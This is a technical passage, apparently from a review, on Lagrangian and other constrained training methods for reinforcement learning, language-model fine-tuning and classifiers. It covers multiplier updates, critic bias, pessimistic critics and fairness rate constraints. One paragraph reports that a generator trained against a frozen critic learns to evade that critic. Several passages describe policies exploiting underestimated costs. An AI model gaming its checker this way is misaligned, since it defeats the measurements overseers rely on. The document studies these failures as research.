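The method still needs tuning. In the same task, raising one of its gains from 0.01 to 1 increased the violation rate from 20% to 70%. The baseline results also vary between experiments. On RacecarGoal, plain TRPO exceeded the limit during 64% of training in the main comparison and 87% in a sensitivity test.

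These figures are from training, and a finished policy can be much safer. On a simulated swimmer, finished policies trained with disturbance rejection had lower violation rates than those trained with PID (14% against 28% with PPO, and 12% against 38% with TRPO). Their reward was about the same with PPO (29.4 against 30.1) and higher with TRPO (36.3 against 28.7). So a better update rule need not reduce reward, at least in this task.

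### Prices that change within an episode

Multipliers usually change only between batches of episodes, which is too late to help a run that is already using up its budget. *Lagrangian or Lyapunov?* (Jeong, Ko and Hong, 2026) compares them with a faster mechanism in a simulated mobile network. Each base station has an energy budget, and each user has a budget for handovers (switches from one station to another). The simulator measures energy use and handovers exactly.

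The Lagrangian version updates its multipliers after each episode. The other version keeps a running total of budget use, called a *virtual queue*, and uses it to update the penalty on budget use in every time slot. One queue-based policy came close to its final performance after a single training episode. When budgets were tight, however, its penalty rose too late to spread budget use over the episode. Rescaling the penalty greatly narrowed the gap between this policy and the Lagrangian methods, which needed more training.

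Jeong and colleagues needed their budgets to hold in every run, so once the trained policies were in use, they blocked any action that would exceed a budget rather than relying on either kind of price for compliance. The prices only influenced how the policies spread out their use of the budgets. Blocking actions requires a cost that the system can predict before it acts.

### Multipliers that vary by state

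Even a well-timed multiplier gives cost the same weight in every state, which can make a policy too cautious in open space and not cautious enough near hazards. A limit on average cost also allows dangerous moments as long as enough safe ones offset them. A *state-wise constraint* prevents this by requiring safety from every state, so each state needs its own multiplier. Because a robot's position and speed can take infinitely many values, researchers train a neural network to output the multiplier for any given state.

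A network that outputs the multiplier cannot change it for one state without also changing it for similar ones. Suppose the multiplier is a weighted sum of features, and the feature vectors of a hazard and of a safe place beside it have length 1 and a dot product of 0.8. With a step size of 1, a violation of 1 at the hazard raises the multiplier there by 1 and the multiplier at the safe place by 0.8. If the safe place has neither a violation nor slack, its own data will not bring its multiplier back down.

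Jiaming Zhang and colleagues identify this over-penalising of safe regions near hazards as one cause of unstable training. Another is forgetting. As the policy changes, it visits different states, and the network can stop penalising places that are still dangerous.

Their remedy starts by calculating a target for every sampled state:

target = max(0, current multiplier + ρ × expected future violation),

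where ρ is the weight of a quadratic penalty. The network then learns to match these targets. If both multipliers in the example start at zero and ρ is 1, the targets are 1 for the hazard and 0 for the safe place, so training now corrects the spillover. The quadratic penalty also acts on the policy at once, before the multipliers have caught up. Its weight grows while violations remain too large, up to a cap.

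The experiments covered the eight Safety-Gymnasium tasks, with five random seeds and four million steps per run. All the Lagrangian methods used the same underlying training algorithm. A single plain multiplier and an earlier multiplier network both oscillated strongly. PID control and an earlier augmented Lagrangian were steadier but often achieved lower reward. The new method gave the best overall balance of reward and cost. A version that kept the quadratic penalty but trained the multiplier network by gradient ascent oscillated more, which suggests that matching the targets contributes to stability separately from the penalty.

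The convergence theorem in the same paper does not explain this success, because it assumes that reward is concave and cost convex in the policy, and that the networks represent their functions exactly. The experiments also set the limit on expected future cost at 0.1 instead of zero to avoid excessive caution. With a limit of zero, the targets could never fall below the current multipliers, because cost is never negative.

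### Do the multipliers show where the danger is?

Jiaming Zhang and colleagues describe the learned multipliers as well calibrated to risk. They support this with maps of the multiplier at each position for robots moving at different speeds. In the Goal task, the multiplier is high at obstacles. As speed increases, it falls inside the obstacles, because a fast robot leaves them sooner, and rises around them, because a fast robot needs more room to brake. The earlier network instead assigns a high multiplier almost everywhere at high speed.

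In the Circle task, the map is symmetrical for a stationary robot. When the robot moves east, the high values shift to the right and peak where its momentum and turn both carry it towards the boundary. In the Goal task, the pattern also makes sense at speeds the robot rarely reached in training.

The maps show that the multipliers vary with danger in a physically sensible way. But calibration normally means that violations occur as often as the predicted risk implies, and the maps do not compare the two. A multiplier also depends on what the robot would gain by breaking the limit. By complementary slackness, it can be positive only where the constraint binds, so a dangerous place with nothing to attract the robot could have a multiplier of zero. The method also adjusts its multipliers using a learned critic's estimate of the future cost from each state, rather than directly from the simulator's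 costs.

### State-wise multipliers on real robots

*Real-world Reinforcement Learning from Suboptimal Interventions* (Zhao, Jin and colleagues, 2025) applies the idea to physical robots. A person can take over the controls during training, and the robot learns from these interventions as well as from its own attempts. But people are more reliable at some stages than at others. When hanging up a decorative knot, the operators picked it up in much the same way each time, but their actions varied widely when the work required precision.

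The constraint therefore depends on how consistent people are:

distance between the robot's action and the average human action ≤ κ × spread of human actions,

where κ sets how strict the rule is. Suppose κ is 1 and the robot's action differs from the human average by 0.1. If the human spread in that state is 0.02, this is a violation, and the multiplier rises to pull the robot towards the human action. If the spread is 0.2, the robot is within its limit and can look for something better.

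This approach reached a 90% success rate in at most half the time taken by HIL-SERL, a leading method for training real robots with human help. It also reached 100% on long tasks where other reinforcement learning methods struggled. The learning speed is good, but the constraint is on closeness to human behaviour rather than on harm. The system also uses a learned model to estimate the average and spread of human behaviour, so it lacks the exact readings a simulator provides.

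### When one multiplier changes every weight

With several constraints, the optimiser can upset the balance that the multipliers set. *Constrained Group Relative Policy Optimization* (Girgis, de Schaetzen and colleagues, 2026) studies this problem in GRPO, a popular way of training language models. GRPO generates a group of responses to each prompt and scores them. It subtracts the group's average from each score and divides by the group's standard deviation. The result, called the *advantage*, determines whether a response becomes more or less likely.

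The obvious way to add constraints is to combine the reward and the weighted costs into one score, then normalise the total. For example, a robot might make four attempts to reach a goal without touching lava or letting its battery run low.

| Attempt | Reaches goal | Touches lava | Battery runs low |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| B | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| C | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| D | 0 | 0 | 1 |

Each column has a standard deviation of 0.5. After normalisation, a term's effective weight is

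its multiplier × its own standard deviation ÷ the standard deviation of the total.

Suppose the reward weight and both multipliers are 1. The total score has a standard deviation of 0.87, so each term has an effective weight of 0.58. If the lava multiplier rises to 4, the standard deviation of the total rises to 2.12 and lava's effective weight rises to 0.94. The effective weights of the goal and the battery both fall to 0.24, although their settings have not changed.

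A small multiplier can also have a large effect. If nearly every attempt reaches the goal, the goal column might have a standard deviation of only 0.1. A weight of 0.7 on the goal then contributes 0.07 to the total, while a multiplier of 0.3 on lava contributes 0.15.

The proposed fix is to normalise each term separately and then apply the multipliers, as earlier work on GRPO with several objectives had done. In the example, the weights on the goal, lava and battery are then 1, 4 and 1, as intended. Girgis and colleagues also make the weights add up to 1 in their experiments, so raising one still lowers the others, but the extra effect of the shared divisor disappears.

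The experiment compared the two versions in a 10 × 10 grid with lava and a battery, using five seeds and a limit of 1% on each kind of violation. When the total was normalised, both violation rates fell almost to zero early in training and stayed there, even though the multipliers were small, so the policy was more cautious than the limits required. When each term was normalised separately, training varied less between seeds and the violation rates rose towards the permitted level.

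The fix, which divides each term by its own standard deviation, changes the relative weight of reward and constraint. Dividing the total by one number would keep the ratio set by the multipliers, at least within a single group. In a group of 16 responses, the standard deviation of a yes-or-no violation is 0.24 if one response violates the constraint and 0.5 if eight do. The same multiplier therefore penalises each violation about twice as heavily in the first case. Girgis and colleagues acknowledge that their method does not exactly preserve the original Lagrangian. As a result, its multipliers are no longer the shadow prices of the original problem.

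### Fixed weights against learned multipliers

Girgis and colleagues also compared fixed and learned weights for a driving model with three billion parameters. The reward covered progress and comfort. Three constraints required the model to avoid at-fault collisions, stay within the drivable area and drive in the right direction, each in 99% of cases. The table gives results on difficult real scenes held out for testing. The overall score runs from 0 to 1, and any serious violation reduces a scene's score to zero.

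| Method | Stays in drivable area | Progress | Overall score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 0.789 | 0.836 | 0.651 |
| Equal fixed weights | 0.661 | 0.954 | 0.490 |
| Fixed weights chosen from the model's weaknesses | 0.765 | 0.890 | 0.623 |
| Learned multipliers, total normalised | 0.887 | 0.868 | 0.743 |
| Learned multipliers, terms normalised separately | 0.928 | 0.796 | 0.774 |

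Both sets of fixed weights in the table use separate normalisation, so they are comparable with the last row. The overall score was 0.490 with one set and 0.623 with the other. Both left the model worse than before, even though the second set put 80% of the weight on staying within the drivable area. The learned multipliers improved compliance but reduced progress somewhat. Two sets of weights are a small sample, though, and a wider search might have found fixed weights that came closer to the learned multipliers' results.

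Separate normalisation also helped with grade-school mathematics problems, where a program can check the answers. The reward favoured short solutions, and the constraints covered correctness and format. With a seven-billion-parameter model, normalising the terms separately gave 89% correct answers at an average length of 257 tokens (the pieces of text a model processes), compared with 73% at 120 tokens when normalising the total. A Lagrangian version of PPO, which uses a learned critic to predict reward, also reached 89%, so avoiding GRPO's shared divisor may matter more than how it is avoided.

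In these experiments, the multiplier usually pushes the policy in the right direction when the simulator measures the violation correctly, but the policy may take a long time to respond. On the two car tasks, the share of training spent over the limit ranged from 29% to 81%, depending on the update rule and the training algorithm. In the driving tests, the best model in the table avoided at-fault collisions in 95.7% of real test scenes and 85.3% of harder synthetic ones, below the 99% required in training. The simulator scored those scenes exactly too, but the multipliers could no longer adjust because training had ended.

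## What happens when the cost is estimated by a learned critic

A simulator can compute the exact cost of each step, but a policy also needs an estimate of an action's future costs, which usually comes from a learned critic. If the multiplier is updated using the critic's estimates instead of the costs that have occurred, an error in the critic can make the constraint ineffective.

### How an error travels round the loop

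Suppose we add a third action to the earlier two-action problem. Action A still has reward 1 and cost 1, action B has reward 0 and cost 0, and average cost may not exceed 0.5. Action C has reward 0.9 and a true cost of 1, so it is strictly worse than A. But the critic has little data on C and estimates its cost at 0.4.

Without a constraint, the policy always chooses A. With one, the critic's cost estimate for A exceeds the limit by 0.5, so the multiplier λ rises. Once λ passes about 0.17, C scores higher than A, because 0.9 − 0.4λ is greater than 1 − λ. The policy moves to C, the measured cost drops below the limit, and λ falls. With a step size of 0.3, training settles into a cycle of five updates with C and one with A. The measured cost averages exactly 0.5, but the true cost is 1 at every step, the same as with no constraint.

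Now suppose the multiplier uses the actual costs, and only the policy relies on the critic. The multiplier keeps rising while the policy chooses C. When it reaches about 2.25, the policy switches to B and then alternates between B and C.

| Critic's estimate for C | What the multiplier reads | Actions chosen | Multiplier | Average true cost | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (accurate) | either | A and B equally | about 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
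| 0.4 | critic's estimate | mostly C, sometimes A | about 0.2 | 1 | 0.92 |
| 0.4 | observed cost | B and C equally | about 2.25 | 0.5 | 0.45 |

The last row resembles the design Stooke and colleagues used, in which the multiplier follows the costs the simulator returned. The bad critic reduces the reward somewhat and more than doubles the multiplier, but the policy still meets the limit on average.

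Some errors do less harm. If the readings are too high as often as too low, regardless of what the policy does, the errors largely cancel in the multiplier's running total. When the multiplier is near zero, its floor removes the effect of some low readings but no high ones, so noise makes the system slightly more cautious. A constant bias only shifts the effective limit, as with the meter that reads 0.5 too low.

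The error on C is worse because the constraint itself leads the policy to choose C. The critic is right about the other two actions, and an unconstrained policy would never have chosen C. A higher multiplier increases the gain from any action whose cost the critic underestimates, so it also pushes the policy more strongly toward the critic's mistakes.

### Why minimising a noisy estimate makes it too low

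Even if a critic's errors are random, it tends to underestimate the cost of the actions a policy chooses, because the policy favours actions with low estimates. Suppose two actions both have a true cost of 10, and the critic's estimate for each is independently equally likely to be 8 or 12. Each estimate is right on average. But if the policy picks the action with the lower estimate, that estimate is 8 three times out of four, so it averages 9. With ten such actions, the average is about 8.

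The bias then compounds. A critic usually learns by comparing its estimate for one step with the cost of that step plus its own discounted estimate for the next. If choosing the next action with the lowest estimated cost reduces that sum by 0.1 every time, and the discount factor is 0.99, the total underestimate grows to about 10.

Wu, Tang and colleagues (2024) make this argument in *Off-Policy Primal-Dual Safe Reinforcement Learning* about *off-policy* methods, which reuse data collected by earlier policies. These methods need far fewer interactions with the environment than *on-policy* ones, which learn only from the current policy's behaviour. But the stored data may contain little information about the actions that the current policy prefers, so the critic's errors are larger.

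Wu and colleagues also explain why an error in cost matters more than an error in reward. A policy can still improve with badly wrong reward estimates if they rank the actions correctly, whereas the multiplier compares cost with an absolute limit. If the true cost is just over the limit and the estimate just under it, the multiplier falls when it should rise.

To measure the bias, they trained a Lagrangian version of SAC, a standard off-policy algorithm, on simulated control tasks. Periodically, they ran the current policy for 100 episodes and compared its average discounted cost with the critic's estimate. The critic severely underestimated the cost, and the policy complied poorly with the limit. This is good evidence that the bias occurs in practice, because they could measure the true cost in the simulator.

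Two later papers treat cost underestimation as a general problem. *Off-Policy Safe Reinforcement Learning with Constrained Optimistic Exploration* (2026) attributes the poor safety of off-policy Lagrangian methods, including those with PID control, to this underestimation. *Controlling Underestimation Bias in Constrained Reinforcement Learning for Safe Exploration* (2026) extends the diagnosis to methods that have no multiplier and enforce the constraint directly on the policy. If that is right, a better update rule for the multiplier will not solve the problem.

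### Estimating on the high side

The usual remedy is to make the critic deliberately pessimistic. Wu and colleagues train several cost critics on the same data from different starting weights and use

average estimate + k × standard deviation of the estimates,

where k sets the degree of caution. If four critics give 8, 9, 11 and 12, the average is 10 and the standard deviation about 1.6. With k = 2, the policy and the multiplier work with a cost of about 13.2, so an action that seemed to satisfy a limit of 12 no longer does.

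This caution rules out some safe policies. Wu and colleagues therefore add the quadratic penalty of the augmented Lagrangian, which damps oscillation and keeps the policy near one solution. New data then come from around that solution, so the critics' estimates there grow closer together and the safety margin shrinks, even though k is unchanged.

They tested the combined method on Safety Gym and on simulated robots with speed limits, using six random seeds. The method reached about the same reward and compliance as the best on-policy methods, with far fewer samples and fewer violations during training. With k set to 0, violations rose markedly, and on two of the tasks the policy never came to satisfy the limit. Without the quadratic penalty, training oscillated severely.

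Disagreement between critics reveals only some of their errors, however. In one task, where a robot presses buttons and costs are rare, even the cautious estimate did not exceed the true cost early in training. The critics had all learned from the same data, which contained few examples of harm. When critics make the same mistake, the standard deviation of their estimates is small, so the margin is too small to offset the error.

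Wu and colleagues also tried the cautious critic on a real advertising platform, where a policy placed bids for 47,244 advertisers over four weeks. The constraint was each advertiser's target return on investment, and the policy could change only once a week. In the fourth week, the method collected more than twice the payments of the next best method (226 against 96, in normalised units). It still missed the return target in 17.3% of cases, compared with 19.5% for the next best method.

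*Controlling Underestimation Bias in Constrained Reinforcement Learning for Safe Exploration* instead proposes keeping a memory of high-cost regions and adding an artificial cost that steers the policy away from them. This corrects errors about dangers the system has already encountered, but it is less clear how it would help the first time the system encounters a new one.

Pessimism matters most in *offline* training, where the system learns from a fixed dataset and never acts, so it never observes the true cost of action C. An online system that chooses C soon observes that cost, and the critic can learn from it, but only after the harm has happened. *Feasibility-Aware Pessimistic Estimation* (2025) trains the cost critic to fit the data while keeping its average estimate for unsafe and unfamiliar actions above a chosen threshold. This is itself a constrained problem, which the method solves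 with a second Lagrange multiplier inside the critic's training.

With a cautious critic, the multiplier may be high because the policy is causing harm or because the critics have too little data to agree that it isn't. Both are reasons for caution, but distinguishing them requires more data.

### One critic for everything, or one for each constraint

Some methods train a single *mixed critic* instead of separate critics for reward and cost. It predicts the combined quantity that the policy maximises, which is future reward minus each multiplier times the corresponding future cost. This needs fewer networks, but the critic's correct output changes whenever a multiplier does.

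Suppose that a state leads to a future reward of 10 and a future cost of 4. The correct mixed value is 6 when the multiplier is 1 and 2 when it is 2, although neither the environment nor the policy has changed. A critic that closes only a tenth of the gap to its target at each update will lag behind. If the multiplier rises by 0.1 per update, the target falls by 0.4 each time, and the critic's output settles 3.6 above it, which is the correct value from nine updates earlier. The policy therefore trains against a penalty that is too weak while the multiplier is rising because of a violation, and too strong while the multiplier is falling.

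*Dedicated critics*, like those Stooke and colleagues used, avoid this. One predicts the reward of 10, another predicts the cost of 4, and the algorithm combines the two predictions using the current multiplier.

*Why Dedicated Critics*, a 2026 conference paper, gives the first theoretical analysis of the choice between mixed and dedicated critics. It proves that changes in the multipliers bias a mixed critic but not dedicated critics. In experiments on a simple example and on simulated power systems with several constraints, policies trained with dedicated critics satisfied the constraints and those trained with a mixed critic did not.

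In the numerical example, the lag is proportional to how fast the multiplier changes, so it would disappear if the multiplier settled. But multipliers in deep reinforcement learning often keep oscillating, and a critic that responds late adds another delay to a loop that already overshoots. Dedicated critics remove this delay but not the errors described earlier. If the cost estimate is too low, combining the two estimates accurately still gives a wrong result.

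Huang, Yang and Wang (2026) apply the dedicated design in *Physics-Informed Graph-Based Safe RL with Constraint-Specific Critics for Community Battery Coordination*. Their system controls neighbourhood batteries in an electricity network where rooftop solar power pushes the voltage too high by day and car charging pulls it too low at night. One critic predicts the economic reward, and three others predict the total size of the voltage violations, the number of places where they occur, and the overload on power lines. The multipliers appear only in the policy update, not in the critics' training targets, and they respond to the average costs in recent data.

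In simulations, this system reduced the size of voltage violations by up to 80.5% compared with other methods, at a competitive operating cost. But it also represented the network's physics in a new way, so we can't attribute all of the improvement to the critics. Huang and colleagues also rescale each critic's signal separately before combining them, which changes the balance between reward and constraints much as it did in the GRPO experiments.

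### Learning the measurement while optimising against it

*Simultaneous Learning and Optimization via Misspecified Saddle Point Problems* (Ahmadi and Yazdandoost Hamedani, 2025) examines whether training can reach the right answer while the measurement it relies on is still improving. It studies a saddle-point problem that depends on an unknown parameter, θ. A separate learning problem runs at the same time and produces increasingly accurate estimates of θ from data. If θ were estimated first and the optimisation done afterwards, any remaining error in θ would carry over permanently into the solution.

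Their simplest algorithm uses the latest estimate of θ in each primal-dual step. An improved version also adjusts the step's momentum for the change in that estimate since the previous round. For problems that are convex in one player's variable and concave in the other's, and where the data determine a single θ, both versions have an error of order (log K)/K after K steps. If several values of θ fit the data equally well, the proven rate is slower, at 1/√K, and applies to a narrower class of problems. At 10,000 steps, (log K)/K is about 0.0009 and 1/√K is 0.01.

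These results show that early mistakes need not be permanent. If the faulty meter's error had halved at every update, the multiplier would still have reached 4, because later readings would have revealed the violations that earlier ones missed.

But the estimates must approach the true θ, and the learning problem must not depend on the optimiser's choices. Learned critics rarely meet both conditions. A harm scorer trained once on human judgements and then frozen is independent of the policy, but its estimates do not improve as the policy moves to outputs that the judges never saw. A critic that keeps learning from the policy's behaviour may become more accurate on the outputs the policy produces, but its data then depend on the policy. In the example with action C, a critic that never receives new data about C will not converge to the right cost, however long the optimiser runs.

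Several values of θ can also fit the data equally well. Comparisons between responses, for instance, leave a constant offset undetermined. Ahmadi and Yazdandoost Hamedani describe an earlier approach that optimises for the worst of the parameters that fit the data. This resembles the pessimistic critics, except that it guards against ambiguity that more data of the same kind would not resolve. They also report that, in some earlier work on ordinary minimisation, weaker assumptions about the learning problem leave an error term proportional to the initial error in θ.

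### Costs inferred from behaviour or from language

In many tasks nobody can write down the cost function, so the system has to infer the cost of each step as well as predict the total future cost.

*Inverse constrained reinforcement learning* infers costs from demonstrations. The learner is given the reward function and looks for places where experts earned less reward than they could have. Suppose warehouse workers always take a 14-second route although a 10-second one runs through the loading bay. A natural explanation is that the loading bay is off limits, so the learner assigns it a cost.

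Demonstrations do not reveal the cost of a hazard that the workers had no reason to approach. If there is a pit at the end of a corridor they never need to enter, their routes look the same with or without it. Similarly, a constraint that does not bind has a shadow price of zero. A stronger optimiser may find a use for the corridor, and the inferred cost there will be zero. The method can also infer too high a cost, if the workers avoided the loading bay only out of habit.

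Written instructions can cover situations that no demonstrator faced. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Free-form Natural Language Constraints and Pre-Trained Language Models*, Lou, Zhang and colleagues (2024) point out that anyone who writes a cost function by hand must know every harmful object in the environment. In their system, a person states a constraint in ordinary language instead. One language model condenses the constraint into an unambiguous form, and another turns the result into a list of numbers that represents its meaning. A program uses templates to describe the current situation in words, and the second model turns that description into another list. The predicted cost is 1 if the two lists are similar enough and 0 otherwise.

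Lou and colleagues train the second model to compare meanings by giving it pairs of constraints, labelled by whether the two forbid the same thing. It learns to give matching constraints similar representations. The policy then learns with PPO and a Lagrange multiplier, using predicted costs throughout. Lou and colleagues report strong performance and good compliance with the constraints in a grid world with lava, water and grass, and in a robot navigation task. The predictions became much worse without the model that condenses the instructions.

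This makes constraints far easier to state, but it also removes the safeguard in the last row of the table. Training does not use the true costs, so a violation that the predictor misses affects neither the policy nor the multiplier, and more experience does not correct the error. The system also cannot detect a hazard that the templates leave out of the description, because there is nothing to match against an instruction. Similarity of meaning is itself only a stand-in for violation, since a description of a robot stopping safely at the edge of the lava may closely resemble an instruction to keep out of it.

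If the threshold for "similar enough" is too high, the predictor behaves like the meter that always reads zero, and if it is too low, the multiplier rises in response to harmless situations.

### A critic whose claims can be checked

*RLAC* brings an outside check back into training. It aims for an output that satisfies every requirement of a task, such as a biography in which all the claims are true or a program that handles all inputs. Checking every requirement takes a lot of work for biographies and is impossible for most programs. But an output satisfies all of them exactly when it satisfies the one it is most likely to fail, so the method trains a critic to find that one.

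In each round, the generator writes several outputs for each task. For each output, the critic names a requirement that the output probably fails, and an outside validator checks the claim. For biographies, the validator is FactScore, which checks whether the disputed fact appears in the text and agrees with Wikipedia. For programs, the critic proposes a test case. The generator's update makes outputs that passed more likely relative to those that failed. The critic's update favours valid requirements that the output failed over those that were invalid or met.

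The generator's average reward over the critic's choices is a weighted sum over requirements, where each weight is the critic's probability of choosing that requirement. These weights play a similar role to Lagrange multipliers, but they always add up to 1, and they depend on the particular output instead of accumulating past violations.

The biography experiments used 120 people for training and 50 for testing. The table shows the results for eight-sentence biographies written by a model with eight billion parameters.

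| Method | Correct facts | Incorrect facts | FactScore | Validator calls |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 22.5 | 12.0 | 0.653 | none |
| Learned reward model | 23.3 | 8.9 | 0.723 | none |
| Checking every fact | 25.1 | 3.8 | 0.867 | 438,949 |
| RLAC | 24.3 | 3.0 | 0.889 | 76,800 |

RLAC slightly outscored the method that checks every fact, with less than a fifth of the calls. Its score first fell from 0.653 to 0.641, while the critic was still poor at finding mistakes. However, FactScore was both the validator in training and the measure of success, so the table cannot show FactScore's own errors.

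The programming results are more independent, because they come from separate benchmarks. RLAC raised the average score of one seven-billion-parameter model from 50.8 to 53.2, compared with 52.3 for training on ready-made tests and 49.1 for training with a learned reward model. A second version of the model scored 55.1 before training, 56.6 with RLAC, 55.9 with ready-made tests and 55.3 with the learned reward model. These gains are modest, but RLAC used 2,000 training problems while the other methods used about 22,000, and it ran 97.5% fewer test cases than the method based on ready-made tests.

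One experiment tested what the outside validator contributes by replacing its verdicts with random ones. A separate comparison kept the real validator but froze the critic. These results are for a smaller model, with four billion parameters.

| Version | Correct facts | Incorrect facts | FactScore |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 19.6 | 12.1 | 0.619 |
| Random verdicts | 19.8 | 12.8 | 0.607 |
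| Real validator, frozen critic | 17.8 | 3.8 | 0.825 |
| Real validator, trained critic | 21.6 | 4.8 | 0.817 |

With random verdicts instead of a real validator, the whole benefit disappeared. With the validator, even a frozen critic produced a slightly higher FactScore than a trained one. So the validator, not the contest between generator and critic, ties training to the facts. The contest's contribution is harder to see from the score alone. Against the frozen critic, the generator avoided errors partly by writing fewer facts, including fewer correct ones. FactScore missed this because it measures the share of facts that are correct and does not directly reward including more of them.

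Training a model against a frozen critic can teach it to evade that critic. By the later rounds, about 81% of the facts the frozen critic flagged as suspicious were correct, compared with about 60% for the trained critic. In programming, the share of the frozen critic's tests that exposed a real error fell from 42.3% to 33.9%, while the trained critic's share stayed above 39%. The effect on the finished model was small, at least on HumanEval, where it solved 92.1% of problems with a frozen critic and 93.3% with a trained one, a difference of about two problems out of 164.

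The extreme test of random verdicts shows that the method needs a validator that carries some information, but not how accurate the validator must be. The programming experiments, where validation was also imperfect, suggest that the method tolerates some noise. A systematic error would be more serious. If Wikipedia repeats a false claim about someone, the validator passes that claim every time, and the critic gets no reward for pointing out the error. Training then discourages the critic from raising that objection, even though it is correct.

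## Classifiers and recommender systems with constraints on measured outcomes

Some omitted quantities need no learned critic, because designers can count them. A bank can count how many applicants in each age group its classifier approves, and a video platform can count shares. But a count is hard to train on. Gradient training uses how a tiny change in each parameter would alter the loss, and a tiny change usually flips no decisions, so the count has a slope of zero almost everywhere.

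### Constraints on rates

Cotter, Jiang and colleagues (2018), in *Optimization with Non-Differentiable Constraints*, study limits on how often a classifier gives a positive or negative answer on chosen sets of examples. They call these *rate constraints*, and many practical requirements take this form:

- *Statistical parity* requires similar rates of positive answers across groups. *Equal opportunity* requires this only among people whose correct label is positive.
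- *Recall* is the share of truly positive examples that the classifier labels positive.
- *Churn* is the share of decisions that change when a new classifier replaces an old one.

The usual workaround is to replace the count with a smooth surrogate, which can overstate or understate it. Suppose at least 80% of answers must be positive, and the classifier gives a positive answer when its score is zero or more. The sigmoid surrogate converts each score to a number between 0 and 1. If seven of ten examples score 5 and the other three score −0.1, the sigmoid values average 0.84, but only 70% of the answers are positive. The hinge surrogate gives each example a penalty of max(0, 1 − score), and the total penalty is never less than the number of negative answers. If all ten examples score 0.5, the average penalty is 0.5, as if half the answers were negative, although all of them are positive.

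### A game with two different payoffs

Cotter and colleagues use the surrogate only where training needs a slope. The model's update needs one, but the multiplier's update needs only the size of the violation, which a count can supply. They call the result the *proxy-Lagrangian*. With one constraint, the model tries to minimise

w₀ × loss + w₁ × surrogate violation,

while the multiplier player chooses the weights to maximise

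w₁ × counted violation.

The weights cannot be negative and must add up to 1. Weight moves from the loss to the constraint when the count breaks the limit, and back to the loss when the count is within the limit, even if the surrogate still shows a violation.

An ordinary Lagrangian is a zero-sum game because both players compete over the same number. In the proxy-Lagrangian, they have different payoffs. For example, raising one score from −0.5 to −0.1 lowers the hinge penalty from 1.5 to 1.1, which improves the model's payoff, but the count does not change, so the multiplier player's payoff stays the same.

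This makes the game harder to solve. A saddle point is a *Nash equilibrium* of a zero-sum game, and no known algorithm efficiently finds Nash equilibria of non-zero-sum games in general. *Two-Player Games for Efficient Non-Convex Constrained Optimization* (2018), an earlier paper on the method, therefore uses a weaker solution concept, which Cotter and colleagues call a *semi-coarse correlated equilibrium*. It is a distribution over pairs of models and weights in which the model player could gain almost nothing by switching to any single fixed model. The multiplier player could gain almost nothing from any substitution rule, such as "whenever the weight was on the loss, put it on the constraint instead".

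Cotter and colleagues prove that the weaker equilibrium is enough to keep the average counted violation across the distribution close to zero or below. The performance guarantee is looser, since it compares the average loss only with that of the best model that satisfies the stricter surrogate constraint. For neural networks, both guarantees assume an optimiser that comes close to the best model at every step, which gradient training may not do.

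The guarantees cover a distribution over models, so the finished classifier picks one of the stored models at random for each decision. Training may produce thousands of models, but a linear programme can find a mixture that is at least as good and contains at most one more model than there are constraints. For example, if one model has 10% error and is 2 points over the limit, and another has 14% error and is 2 points under, an equal mixture has 12% error and meets the limit exactly. Some applicants' outcomes depend on the random choice. Cotter and colleagues acknowledge that people may find this unfair, and that random classifiers are harder to test.

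### Results on fairness, recall and churn

They tested the method on three public datasets and four problems from Google. The table covers six of the seven and compares unconstrained training with the small randomised mixture. For each task, it shows the largest constraint violation, in percentage points.

| Task and constraint | Test error: unconstrained | Test error: constrained | Test violation: unconstrained | Test violation: constrained | Training violation: constrained |
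|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bank marketing: parity across age groups | 9.4% | 9.5% | 1.5 | 0.2 | 0 |
| Income: equal opportunity by race and sex | 14.3% | 14.3% | 5.6 | 5.6 | 1.8 |
| Reoffending: equal opportunity by race and sex | 31.1% | 31.7% | 10.8 | 1.1 | 0 |
| Matching business listings: mainly 95% recall in each country | 15.2% | 19.8% | 23.6 | 9.0 | 0 |
| Map searches: no less accurate than the old classifier in any of ten regions | 31.0% | 30.0% | 3.2 | 1.8 | 0 |
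| Filtering search results: churn on the old classifier's correct decisions | 27.6% | 32.4% | 32.3 | 1.3 | 0 |

The constraint reduced the test violation in five of the six tasks. It lowered accuracy slightly in the fairness tasks and more in the recall and churn tasks. The filtering classifier still made fewer errors than the one it would replace, which had an error rate of 39.7%.

With an exact count, the multipliers brought the violation on the business listings' training data to zero, but on new data recall or accuracy still missed its limit by up to 9 points. Some countries had very few examples, so the model could satisfy the constraint on those examples without learning to satisfy it on others. The income data had a similar weakness, with only 345 positive training examples for Black people. Cotter and colleagues advise designers to expect this problem and to set limits stricter than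 they need. They also report that follow-up work reduced it by giving the two players different data.

The evidence that the proxy-Lagrangian works better than a plain hinge is mixed. It usually did better on the training data, but Cotter and colleagues call the comparison on test data inconclusive. With the hinge for both players, for example, the business-listing classifier missed its limits by only 2.8 points, but its error rose to 25.4%. Randomisation mattered less than the theory suggests. The best single model from training was often as good as the mixture, although the last model was clearly worse than the best one in four of the seven tasks.

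A classifier can also meet a rate constraint in a useless way. On the bank data, the last model from hinge training predicted that nobody would sign up, which gives every age group the same rate. A badly worded limit can even reward more false positives. If no group's false positive rate may exceed 125% of the overall rate, raising the overall rate from 4% to 20% raises each group's limit from 5% to 25%. Cotter and colleagues warn against such limits and generally prefer a fixed margin in percentage points.

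The remaining experiment is the most relevant to misaligned proxies. Clicks on news articles are plentiful, but people click on catchy headlines as well as on relevant news. Cotter and colleagues suggest training on the plentiful data while requiring a minimum accuracy on a small set of expert-labelled *steering examples*. They tested this on a classifier that decides which business results are worth showing, using about 71,000 noisy training labels and 1,814 expert ones. Training on the noisy labels alone gave an error of 36% on the expert set, above the target of 33%. With the constraint, the classifier met the target, and its error on the noisy test data was only slightly higher (35.6% instead of 35.4%). But they do not report its accuracy on fresh expert labels, so the small set may have the same weakness as the small countries.

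### The case against fixed penalties

Cotter and colleagues prefer constraints to penalties partly because a requirement such as "80% recall in India" means the same thing however many other requirements there are. Ramirez and colleagues argue that constraints also help with accountability, because outsiders can check a stated limit. They add that lowering a penalty weight relaxes a requirement, just as raising its limit does, but can look like routine tuning.

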